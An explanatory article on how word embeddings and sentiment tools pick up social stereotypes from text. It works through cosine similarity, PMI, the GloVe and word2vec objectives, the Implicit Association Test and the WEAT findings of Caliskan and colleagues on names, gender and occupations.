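# How word embeddings and sentiment tools absorb human stereotypes: the evidence from names and word associations

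## What are word embeddings, sentiment tools and implicit association tests?

Programs that learn word meanings from large collections of text also learn the stereotypes in that text. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that, in a widely used set of word vectors, European-American first names were closer to pleasant words than African-American first names were. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reported that a Google tool that scores the feeling of a sentence from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive) gave "I'm straight" a 0 and "I'm gay" a -0.2.

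The finding about names came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and from a test modelled on one that psychologists give to people. The score for "I'm gay" came from a commercial Google product. Motherboard (2017), the technology site that exposed the problem, asked Google how it had trained the product, but Google declined to explain.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

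A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors. The simplest kind of vector is a row of counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count how often certain words occur near "cherry", "digital" and "information" in Wikipedia. Three of those counts are enough to place each word in a three-dimensional space:

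| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

If we draw each row as an arrow from a common starting point, "digital" and "information" point in nearly the same direction, and "cherry" points off along the "pie" axis. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

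cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cherry" and "information" the steps are:

- dot product: (442 × 5) + (8 × 3,982) + (2 × 3,325) = 40,716
- length of "cherry": √(442² + 8² + 2²) ≈ 442.1
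- length of "information": √(5² + 3,982² + 3,325²) ≈ 5,187.7
- cosine: 40,716 / (442.1 × 5,187.7) ≈ 0.018

The same calculation for "digital" and "information" gives 0.996. Common words have large counts with almost everything, so without dividing by the lengths of the arrows, they would look similar to almost everything. With the division, the cosine compares only the arrows' directions. Counts are never negative, so the cosines in this example fall between 0 and 1. The embeddings that most software uses also contain negative numbers, so their cosines range from -1 to 1.

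Those embeddings are also much more compact. A vector with one count for every word in the vocabulary would have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero, so practical methods compress the information into 50 to 1,000 numbers. The individual numbers no longer have clear meanings, but people can still interpret a word's position relative to other words. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes a well-known set of vectors called GloVe, lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" as "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Most of the unfamiliar words are scientific names for groups of frogs.

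Directions in the space also carry meaning. In the most famous example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result whose closest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen" or from "brother" to "sister". This helps people look for stereotypes, because once a direction separates male words from female ones, it is easy to check where "nurse" or "engineer" falls along it.

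### Static and contextual vectors

Mikolov and three co-workers at Google introduced the method that became known as word2vec in 2013. Its main attraction was speed, since it could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Stanford researchers released GloVe in 2014. The largest GloVe file contains vectors for 2.2 million distinct words, learned from 840 billion words of web text. Caliskan and colleagues found the pattern with names in this file. Anyone could download it for free, and any developer who built a product on it also got these associations.

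Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the drawback with the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A static method has to represent both meanings with a single vector, which fits neither well. Contextual models, such as Google's BERT and the GPT models behind ChatGPT, process the whole sentence, so the vector for "bank" changes depending on whether "money" or "river" is nearby.

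The two kinds of embedding are connected, because a large language model begins with a static vector for each word or piece of a word, then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding text. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) investigates how much of a word's contextual meaning is already present in that starting vector by grouping the static vectors into clusters and inspecting the clusters by hand.

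Static vectors also remain in use on their own, mostly because they need little computation. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, built a Russian search model that represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words. It takes 0.08 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, against 1.43 milliseconds for the contextual model closest to it in quality. That contextual model scores only 2.6 points higher on a 100-point Russian benchmark, though bigger contextual models do much better than either. Averaging also discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

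Less visibly, these older and simpler tools also help select the text used to train newer language models. Companies and research groups that train the models start with far more web text than they want and need a fast way to sort it. Many use fastText, a free library for static word vectors and simple text classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using fastText classifiers to divide web text into 24 topics and give every document a quality score. For a Turkish model, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports a fastText filter that handles about 8,880 documents a second, roughly 90 times as many as the BERT classifier it was trained to copy. The two agreed on 94.4% of a batch that neither had seen in training.

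Researchers still use static vectors for other reasons. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors because the 2014 ones had no entry for "covid". They say static vectors are still useful for languages with little data, models that need little computing power, and work on interpretability. Linguists can also train one set of vectors on old text and another on recent text to see which words have changed in meaning. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026) does this with word2vec, although researchers now usually use contextual vectors for this.

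### How a sentiment tool arrives at a score

Sentiment tools score text from negative to positive, and companies use them to sift product reviews or gauge how readers will react to a message. Most follow one of two designs.

The older design counts words from a list. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words for valence, or how pleasant they are. In one set of ratings that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "courageous" gets 8.0, "music" 7.7 and "heartbreak" 2.5. Other lists only mark each word as positive or negative. *Web Usage Mining* (Ponzetto, 2025) gives "good", "amazing" and "beautiful" as positive and "bad", "awful" and "terrible" as negative. The tool looks up every word of a text and combines the results. *Sentiment Recognition using Lexicons (Jurafsky Martin)*, Alex's notes on the textbook, describes the most basic rule, which is to divide the number of positive words by the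 number of negative ones and call the text positive if the ratio exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1, "good food, awful service, terrible room" has a ratio of one half and is classed as negative.

This method is easy to inspect, but it also makes mistakes easily. Ponzetto points out that "quiet" is negative when it describes a phone's speaker and positive when it describes a car's engine, so a list that works for one kind of product can fail on another. The method is useful for text about people because a first name or the word "gay" adds nothing to the score unless someone has put it on the list.

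The newer design learns from examples. Developers collect texts that have already been rated, such as film or restaurant reviews with stars, and a program works out which words go with high ratings and which with low ones. No set of reviews contains every word, and on its own such a program cannot score the missing ones. Embeddings make this possible. A classifier that takes vectors as its input, and has learned that texts with "great" in them are positive, will also treat "superb" as positive because the two vectors lie close together. Jurafsky and Martin present this as one of the main practical benefits of embeddings. However, the classifier will also score words that should not have a score, such as first names. A first name has a vector like any other word, and if that vector lies near those of unpleasant words, the name can lower a sentence's score even though no reviewer ever used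 it.

Some tools combine the designs by feeding scores from a word list into a trained classifier. Google released its tool for public testing in July 2016 as part of its Cloud Natural Language API. Motherboard reported that such products usually use a classifier, probably trained on text such as reviews, but this is an outsider's reconstruction.

### The Implicit Association Test

The psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. It is meant to measure how strongly a person links two ideas without asking them directly.

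In the version about flowers and insects, words such as "tulip", "joy", "wasp" and "awful" appear on a computer screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key. In one part of the test, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another part, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects share one with pleasant words. Most people are slower in this part, even though the words are the same and the task is no harder to understand. In the 1998 study, with 32 participants, the difference was 1.35 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The race version replaces the flowers and insects with faces or names of White and Black people.

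The score, called D, is the difference between a participant's average reaction times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that participant's times across the test. Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds when White shares a key with good and 820 when Black does, and the standard deviation is 400. Then D is (820 - 700) / 400, or 0.30. Scores run from -2 to 2, and researchers usually treat scores within 0.15 of zero as showing no preference.

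Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, report results from 3.3 million Americans who took the race version of the test online between 2007 and 2020. The average D was 0.29. About 65% associated White with good more readily than Black with good, while only 29% said they preferred White people. These percentages may not hold for the whole country, because the participants chose to visit a website about bias. Scores had a weak positive correlation with stated attitudes (0.30).

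Psychologists disagree about what the delay means. The traditional reading is that it reveals a personal attitude that people are unable or unwilling to report. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe an alternative that has gained ground over the past decade. In this view, people learn which things occur together around them without trying to, and the test detects those associations whether or not people agree with them. Some of the figures that Morehouse and Banaji report fit this alternative well. Only 33% of Black participants had scores that favoured their own group, though 56% said they preferred it, and 65% of Asian Americans, who belong to neither group in the test, had scores that favoured White people. These results would be hard to explain if the test measured only personal liking, but they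 are roughly what one would expect from people who have all absorbed the same films, news and conversation. Both readings can be partly right, since the associations people absorb may also shape their attitudes.

Researchers also disagree about whether the score predicts what people do. Morehouse and Banaji, who defend the test, rely heavily on regional averages. Parts of the United States with higher average scores also have wider gaps between Black and White residents in school suspensions, traffic stops and infant birth weight. This is evidence that the test measures something of consequence, but it does not establish that a person with a high score treats people worse than a neighbour with a low one. Critics have long argued that the link between an individual's score and behaviour is weak.

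If the IAT mostly records which things occur together in a person's surroundings, rather than the person's attitudes, then a program that has only processed text should show similar patterns despite having no attitudes. Caliskan and colleagues built their test for embeddings on this parallel, using cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

### Three senses of "bias"

People who write about this subject use "bias" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from it.

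In machine learning, "bias" often means prior information, which is what a program has learned from earlier cases and applies to new ones. Without it, a program could not guess that "tulip" is a more pleasant word than "wasp". Caliskan and colleagues call bias in this sense a prerequisite for intelligent action, and nobody wants to remove all of it.

A stereotype is the same kind of mathematical association, but it concerns a group of people. Caliskan and colleagues call information "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture that are known to lead to harm. The calculation that places flowers near pleasant words also places some names nearer to those words than other names. Identifying which result is a problem requires knowledge of history and society, because the vectors don't mark the difference.

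Unequal treatment is an action by a person, an institution or a program. Caliskan and colleagues call such actions "prejudiced" when they rest on a stereotype. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan measured unequal treatment directly by sending out nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Those with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. A vector can contain a stereotype without causing unequal treatment if no one uses it to make decisions. The score of -0.2 for "I'm gay" is closer to unequal treatment, because the tool has already scored two harmless sentences differently. How much that matters depends on how the score is used. It would hardly affect a company that only charts the average mood of its reviews, but a forum that automatically hid comments scoring below zero would be hiding people's comments because they mentioned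 being gay.

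## How does a program learn a stereotype from which words appear together?

GloVe and word2vec learn only from plain text. They use no dictionary, no list of pleasant words and no record of which first names are common in which groups. If the vector for a name ends up near the vectors for unpleasant words, it is because of the words people wrote around that name and the calculation that turned those words into numbers.

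The calculation counts which words occur near each other, corrects the counts for how common each word is, and compresses the result to about 300 numbers per word. GloVe does the counting in a separate first step. Word2vec never builds a table of counts, and researchers took about a year to work out that its training works toward nearly the same result.

### Counting neighbours

The program slides a window along the text one word at a time and records which words fall inside it. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) used a window of ten words on either side of the central word. They gave closer neighbours more weight, so a word d places away adds 1/d to the count for that pair. In "the nurse finished her shift", the word "her" is two places from "nurse" and adds 1/2 to their count.

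The entries go into a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 400,000 words gives 160 billion cells. In such tables, 75% to 95% of cells are zero because most pairs of words never appear together.

The window shows only that two words are close together. "Nurses are not always women" adds to the count for "nurses" and "women" just as a sentence endorsing the stereotype would. A story about a wrongly jailed man links his name to "jailed" as strongly as a story about a guilty man would. News coverage can therefore link a name to unpleasant words even if no writer meant to insult people with that name.

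### Correcting for common words

Because common words have large counts with almost everything, a popular name will have higher counts than a rare one with nearly every word in the language. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ (pairs of w with c × all pairs) / (pairs with w × pairs with c) ]

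Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 word pairs, and "jail" occurs in 2,000 of them. Name A occurs in 1,000 pairs and name B in 10,000.

| | name A | name B |
|---|---|---|
| pairs with the name | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| meetings with "jail" expected by chance | 2 | 20 |
| actual meetings with "jail" | 8 | 20 |
| actual divided by expected | 4 | 1 |
| PMI (logarithm to base 2) | 2 | 0 |

Only A is associated with "jail", although B appears with it more times in total. "Jail" makes up 0.2% of all pairs and also 0.2% of B's pairs, so B appears with it exactly as often as chance predicts. A appears with it four times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 2.

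The example also shows a weakness of PMI, whose scores are much less stable for rare words than for common ones. A single long article that mentions A near "jail" six times would raise A's count from 2 to 8. B would need 60 extra mentions to reach the same ratio.

Word pairs that never appear together cause another problem, because their score is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Many researchers replace every negative score with zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg offer an intuition for why this works well. People easily think of words that go with "Canada", such as "snow", but struggle to name words that clearly don't, such as "desert".

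### From a table of counts to 300 numbers

To compress the table, the program gives each word two short vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any word's central vector and any word's neighbour vector is close to the value in the matching cell of the table. Mathematicians call this factorising the table. With 300 numbers per vector, 240 million numbers replace the 160 billion cells.

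GloVe finds its vectors by making this quantity as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, wᵢ is the vector for word i, and uⱼ is the neighbour vector for word j. bᵢ and cⱼ are constants, one per word. Engineers call them "bias terms", a name that has nothing to do with stereotypes. For every pair of words, the formula adds the two constants to the dot product of the vectors, subtracts the logarithm of the count, and squares the difference. It then adds up these squared errors over the whole table.

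The factor f weights each error. It is (X/100) to the power 0.75 when the count X is below 100, and 1 otherwise. A count of 8 gets a weight of 0.15, a count of 20 gets 0.30, and a count of zero gets no weight, so training skips the empty cells.

Pennington and colleagues chose logarithms because they wanted differences between vectors to represent ratios between counts. In their example, drawn from a text of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither. Since the difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" relates strongly to "solid" and "gas" but only weakly to "water" and "fashion".

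The same arithmetic applies to people's names. "Jail" makes up 0.8% of the words near name A and 0.2% of those near name B, a ratio of 4, and the difference between the two names' vectors will reflect that ratio.

The constants in GloVe's formula account for much of each word's overall frequency, which leaves the dot product close to PMI. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore treats both GloVe and word2vec as closely related to the PMI table.

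### What word2vec is really computing

Word2vec works by guessing. In its most popular version, the program takes each real pair of neighbours from the text and also makes up k fake pairs by combining the central word with words drawn at random. It then adjusts the vectors to make this as large as possible:

log σ(w · c) + k × (average of log σ(−w · r))

Here w is the vector for the central word, c is the vector for its real neighbour, and r is the vector for a random word. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that a pair is real. So training raises the dot product for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones.

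Nothing in this formula mentions PMI, but Levy and Goldberg proved that it is there. Take the two names again, with k set to 5. A and "jail" form a real pair 8 times. Chance would pair them twice, and the program draws five fakes for every real pair, so they also turn up as a fake pair about 10 times. The eight upward pushes and ten downward pushes balance when the dot product equals log(8/10). For B there are 20 real pairs and about 100 fake ones, and the balance falls at log(20/100). In general:

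w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Changing k shifts every pair by the same amount, so the gap between A and B is log 4 for any k, which corresponds to the factor of four in the table.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors contain enough numbers for every dot product to take its own best value. Real vectors are shorter, so word2vec only approximates PMI, and does so more accurately for frequent pairs than for rare ones. With k at 5, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 39%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7%.

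### Words that never meet

The examples so far have involved words that appear side by side, which is called first-order association. Two words have second-order similarity when they have the same neighbours, whether or not they ever appear together. For example, hardly anyone uses both "tumor" and "tumour" in one sentence, but both spellings occur near "brain", "benign" and "surgeon", so their rows in the table are almost identical and so are their vectors.

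The cosine similarity of two word vectors largely measures second-order similarity, which is how similar the words' surroundings are. Training pulls a word's vector towards the neighbour vectors of the words around it, so two words with the same surroundings get pulled to the same place. This is an intuition supported by a lot of practical success, but Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that word2vec must give similar words a high dot product.

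A rare name's associations come mostly from second-order similarity. Suppose a name appears 2,000 times in a large collection of text. Counting ten words on each side gives it 40,000 neighbours. If "agony" makes up one word in 200,000, it would appear near the name 0.2 times on average by chance. The cell for that pair will most likely be empty, so GloVe will skip it, and the direct count can't show whether the name is associated with "agony".

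If many of the 40,000 neighbours are words such as "police", "victim" and "shooting", which also surround "agony" and "prison", the name's vector will move towards "agony" and "prison". If they are mostly about weddings and holidays, it will move towards "rainbow" and "vacation". A name can therefore lie close to "prison" even if the two never appear within ten words of each other, and deleting sentences that contain both would not remove the association.

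A name still has to appear alongside enough other words to get a usable vector. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) chose the largest GloVe file partly because it covered relatively uncommon names, as they explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of the study of names. They still had to drop some African-American names that were too rare, along with an equal number of European-American ones. A name's rarity can also affect the position of its vector, regardless of what people write about those who have the name.

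### Why counting "male nurse" gives the wrong answer

Counting how often a group word and a job title appear together can misidentify stereotypes in text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". These counts would make nursing seem a more masculine job than playing quarterback.

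The cause is reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what they expect readers to assume. Writers add "male" to "nurse" because they think it will surprise the reader, and most see no need to write "female nurse". PMI can correct for how common "male" and "nurse" are, but it cannot restore the words that people left out.

Even so, the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, trained on Google News, placed "nurse" closer to female words than to male ones. They attribute this to second-order similarity, meaning that "nurse" appears in many of the same contexts as "she", "her" and "mother", which outweighs the misleading phrase. They say only that embeddings may get around reporting bias in some cases. That limit is sensible, because if writers never mention something in any form, there are no contexts to learn from.

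Caliskan and colleagues claim more broadly that compression substantially amplifies the signal in simple co-occurrence, and that raw co-occurrence gave "much weaker results" in earlier pilot work. The evidence for this is thin. The pilot work concerned free associations (the first word that comes to mind when someone hears another), not the implicit associations that the IAT measures. One of the two studies they cite for it is a technical report on the e-mails of the energy company Enron.

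### Tracing a stereotype to particular documents

If stereotypes come from text, it should be possible to find out which text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues did this for GloVe in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). They mainly studied how science words tend to lie closer to male words, and arts words closer to female ones. They measured this with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which has a maximum score of 2.

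The obvious way to find out what one document contributes is to delete it, train new vectors and see how far the score moves. With over a million documents, this would take over a million rounds of training. Brunet and colleagues used a shortcut from statistics called an influence function, which estimates how the solution to a problem would shift if the data changed slightly. For each document, their program:

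- subtracts the document's word pairs from the table of counts
- estimates how the vectors of the test words would move, holding the neighbour vectors and the constants fixed
- recalculates the WEAT score with the new vectors

Holding the other quantities fixed makes the estimate fast, because the program can then treat each word separately and skip words the test does not use.

The researchers checked the estimates by deleting documents and retraining. They had to delete documents in batches, because two rounds of training on identical text differ by more than the effect of a typical article. The estimates matched the real changes almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985 (1 would be a perfect match) for both collections of text and both associations tested.

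The smaller collection was Simple English Wikipedia, with 29,344 articles. The researchers deleted the articles that seemed to contribute most to the WEAT score, choosing them either by their own method or by one based on PPMI. The table shows how much the score changed in each case. A fall of more than 100% means that the association reversed.

| articles deleted | chosen by PPMI | chosen by influence function |
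|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

Across 2,000 randomly chosen sets of words, WEAT scores from the PPMI table accounted for about 73% of the variation in scores from the GloVe vectors. This is better evidence than the pilot work of how far counts fall short. The counts contain most of the pattern, but they are a poor guide to which documents produced it.

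The larger collection held 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and its initial WEAT score was 1.14. Deleting 1,000 selected articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the score, while deleting 10,000 at random made no significant difference. The selection also worked for word2vec, whose score fell from 1.35 to 0.11 after the 10,000 most influential articles were deleted. The new vectors solved analogies just as well.

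A human reader can see why most of the influential newspaper articles had the effect they did. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the pay gap for women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so they affected the association through second-order similarity.

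Removing these few hundred articles would not necessarily remove the stereotype. Many of them contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and the rarer a test word was, the further its vector moved (r² of 0.83). A WEAT score is an average over a few words, so moving the vectors of one or two rare words can change it a lot while the links between more common words change much less. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to manipulate the score. First names are often rare too, so a handful of news stories could plausibly shift their vectors in the same way.

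### Tracing associations in language models

Large language models learn by predicting the next word, and their developers rarely publish the training text. Researchers who want to compare a model with the text it was trained on therefore rely on a few open projects.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, led by "homemaker" at 85%. They then had OLMo models complete neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." and collected more than 3 million responses.

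The base model, which has had no training as an assistant, closely followed the gender imbalances in its training text but exaggerated them. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split between male and female words in the training text, and 35 points away in the model's responses. Versions with further training as assistants mentioned women more often, but still mentioned them less often for jobs that people associate with men.

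These counts reflect both the greater overall frequency of men than women in web text and the stereotypes attached to particular jobs. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates the two, and Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* to follow two models from their first steps of training. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one describing Italy as full of "lazy" people and one describing it as full of "diligent" people. In a sample of each model's training text, they subtracted the PMI of "Italy" with "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" with "lazy", counting words up to 40 places apart. They then checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

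From step 2,000 onwards, both models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the text linked its words more strongly, even after Yahia and colleagues adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training. One of the models, Pythia, trained for 143,000 steps, so the relationship appeared in the first 2% of its training. It grew as the models got better at predicting ordinary text and largely persisted through later training. This fits the idea that a model picks up stereotypes as it learns which words go together.

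It is still a correlation, because no one deleted the sentences about lazy Italians and retrained the model, as Brunet and colleagues did with their newspaper articles. The closest test is a comparison of 25 models that differed only in their training text, and its results were mixed. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of test sentences, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on the two sets. On one set of sentences, filtering for higher-quality documents raised the score for one collection of web text and lowered it for another. Even with identical text, a different random starting point could change the result for some stereotypes. Scores for physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points across ten such models, although that category has only 72 pairs of sentences.

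A more direct approach is to look at what the text says about each group. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built a tool for Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much training data. It finds mentions of demographic groups, then classifies whether the wording is favourable or unfavourable to them. Such a tool could in principle distinguish a sentence that repeats a stereotype from one that rejects it, which a count of neighbouring words cannot do.

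## What did the test of names and pleasant words find?

Caliskan and colleagues published their study in *Science* in April 2017. They used the largest pretrained GloVe file unchanged, so that nobody could suspect them of tuning the vectors and anyone could repeat the work.

They took every word list from an earlier study of people, usually the one whose result they wanted to reproduce. They looked for Implicit Association Tests (IATs) that measured attitudes across society and that used words, because a word embedding has no entry for a photograph of a face. They found eight, and added two tests based on the names from a field experiment on hiring.

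### From cosines to an effect size

The WEAT needs four lists of words. In the main test of names, the target words are 32 European-American names, such as "Adam", and 32 African-American names, such as "Jamel". The attribute words are 25 pleasant words, including "caress", "rainbow" and "diploma", and 25 unpleasant ones, including "filth", "jail" and "poverty". Long lists help because single words are unreliable. The vector for "Will", for example, mixes the name with the verb.

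Each name first gets an association score, which is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant words minus its average cosine similarity to the unpleasant words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Here w is the name, A is the pleasant list and B is the unpleasant list. A score above zero means the name lies closer to the pleasant words.

The test statistic adds up the scores in each group of names, X and Y, and subtracts one total from the other:

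s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

This total grows with the number of names, so the effect size uses averages instead and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose there are only two names in each group. The names in the first group score 0.10 and 0.06, and those in the second score 0.02 and −0.02. The steps are:

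- test statistic: (0.10 + 0.06) − (0.02 − 0.02) = 0.16
- gap between the group averages: 0.08 − 0.00 = 0.08
- standard deviation of the four scores around their average of 0.04: √((0.06² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.06²) / 4) ≈ 0.0447
- effect size: 0.08 / 0.0447 ≈ 1.79

A gap of 0.08 is small on a scale from -1 to 1, but d is close to its maximum of 2 because it measures how cleanly the two groups separate, whatever the distance between them. It would reach 2 if all the names within each group had identical scores, and it would still be 1.79 if every score in the example were ten times smaller. Squaring d and dividing by four gives the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership, which is 80% here.

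Adding the same amount to every score leaves d unchanged too. With scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18, all four names would be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and d would again be 1.79. A high d therefore means that one group is closer to the pleasant words than the other group is, but not that either group is close to the unpleasant ones.

The p-value shows how easily chance could produce the result. The program pools the names, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a higher test statistic than the real one. (The text of the *Science* paper describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, and later researchers have followed the formula.) Four names can be split in only six ways. The real split gives the highest value of the six, but a random split would match it one time in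 six, so a test with only four names could never be convincing.

Two groups of eight names can be pooled and split into new equal groups in 12,870 ways, and two groups of 32 in about 1.8 billion billion ways. With long lists, researchers try a random sample of the splits. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) used 100,000.

### The ten results

All ten tests came out in the same direction as the earlier studies of people. In the table, the group named first is closer to the attribute named first.

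| words compared | attributes | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American, African-American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| the same comparison, names from the hiring experiment | pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | none | 1.50 |
| the same comparison, names from the hiring experiment | pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | none | 1.28 |
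| male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| mathematics, arts | male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| science, arts | male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| mental, physical illness | temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The tests of flowers and musical instruments checked the method, since hardly anyone disputes that flowers are nicer than insects. People's names separated almost as cleanly as flowers and insects. The effect size for names was 1.41, which means that group membership accounts for about half of the variation among the 64 names. A random split would separate the names more strongly less than once in 100 million tries.

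The names from the hiring experiment went through the test twice, with different attribute words. The longer unpleasant list contains "jail", "murder", "assault" and "poverty", which could appear near a name in news reports for reasons that have little to do with whether people like the name. The shorter list contains "agony", "terrible", "horrible", "nasty", "evil", "war", "awful" and "failure". With the shorter list, d fell from 1.50 to 1.28, which is still large, so the result does not depend on the words about crime and poverty.

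The largest effect was for gender. Eight male names, including "John" and "Paul", lay closer to words such as "salary" and "office", while eight female names, including "Amy" and "Lisa", lay closer to "wedding" and "cousins". The science and arts lists are an odd mixture, with "Einstein" and "NASA" in one and "Shakespeare" in the other. Psychologists chose these words for tests on people, who know that Einstein was a man, and some of the effect may come from such facts. The paper separately compares the gender associations of job titles with employment statistics.

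Caliskan and colleagues found similar stereotypes in a finished product, Google Translate. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate translated two sentences using it as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". They got the same result with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. Google's system did not run on the GloVe file, so this is a separate example of the stereotype and does not show how the GloVe vectors would affect an application.

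From these results, Caliskan and colleagues hypothesize that the statistics of language may reflect every implicit bias people have. They also suggest that before looking for a more elaborate explanation of prejudiced decisions, researchers should check whether people could have picked up the pattern simply by learning the language. Ten successes out of ten make the hypothesis worth testing. However, the eight IATs were all well-known tests that had already given clear results in people, and Caliskan and colleagues did not look for associations that exist in language but not in people. They also say that further research should compare language with other sources, especially images.

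### Rare names and the comparison with people

Caliskan and colleagues started with 50 names per group from the 1998 IAT study. They removed the African-American names that were too rare and an equal number of European-American names at random, leaving 32 per group. They also reduced the hiring experiment's names from 18 per group to 16.

Leaving out names with unstable vectors makes sense, but it keeps the more common African-American names from the original list and a random selection of the European-American ones. This should narrow the difference in frequency between the groups, but it probably doesn't remove it. Frequency matters because rare words tend to end up near unpleasant ones. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found this effect in vectors trained on tweets (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, 2022).

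The table's effect sizes for people (1.17) and for word vectors (1.41) measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that the web is more prejudiced than people are. In the 1998 study, 26 people took the race test, and d is their average delay relative to the variation in the measurements. In the WEAT, the cases are 64 words, a number that stays the same however many people wrote the text, and d is the gap between two groups of names relative to the variation among the names.

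GloVe gives each name one vector, which is a kind of average over everyone who wrote that name on the web, so Caliskan and colleagues could not tell how much the writers differed. The same average could come from a mild association shared by nearly all the writers or a strong one held by a minority. Caliskan and colleagues also point out that the writers do not represent any particular population.

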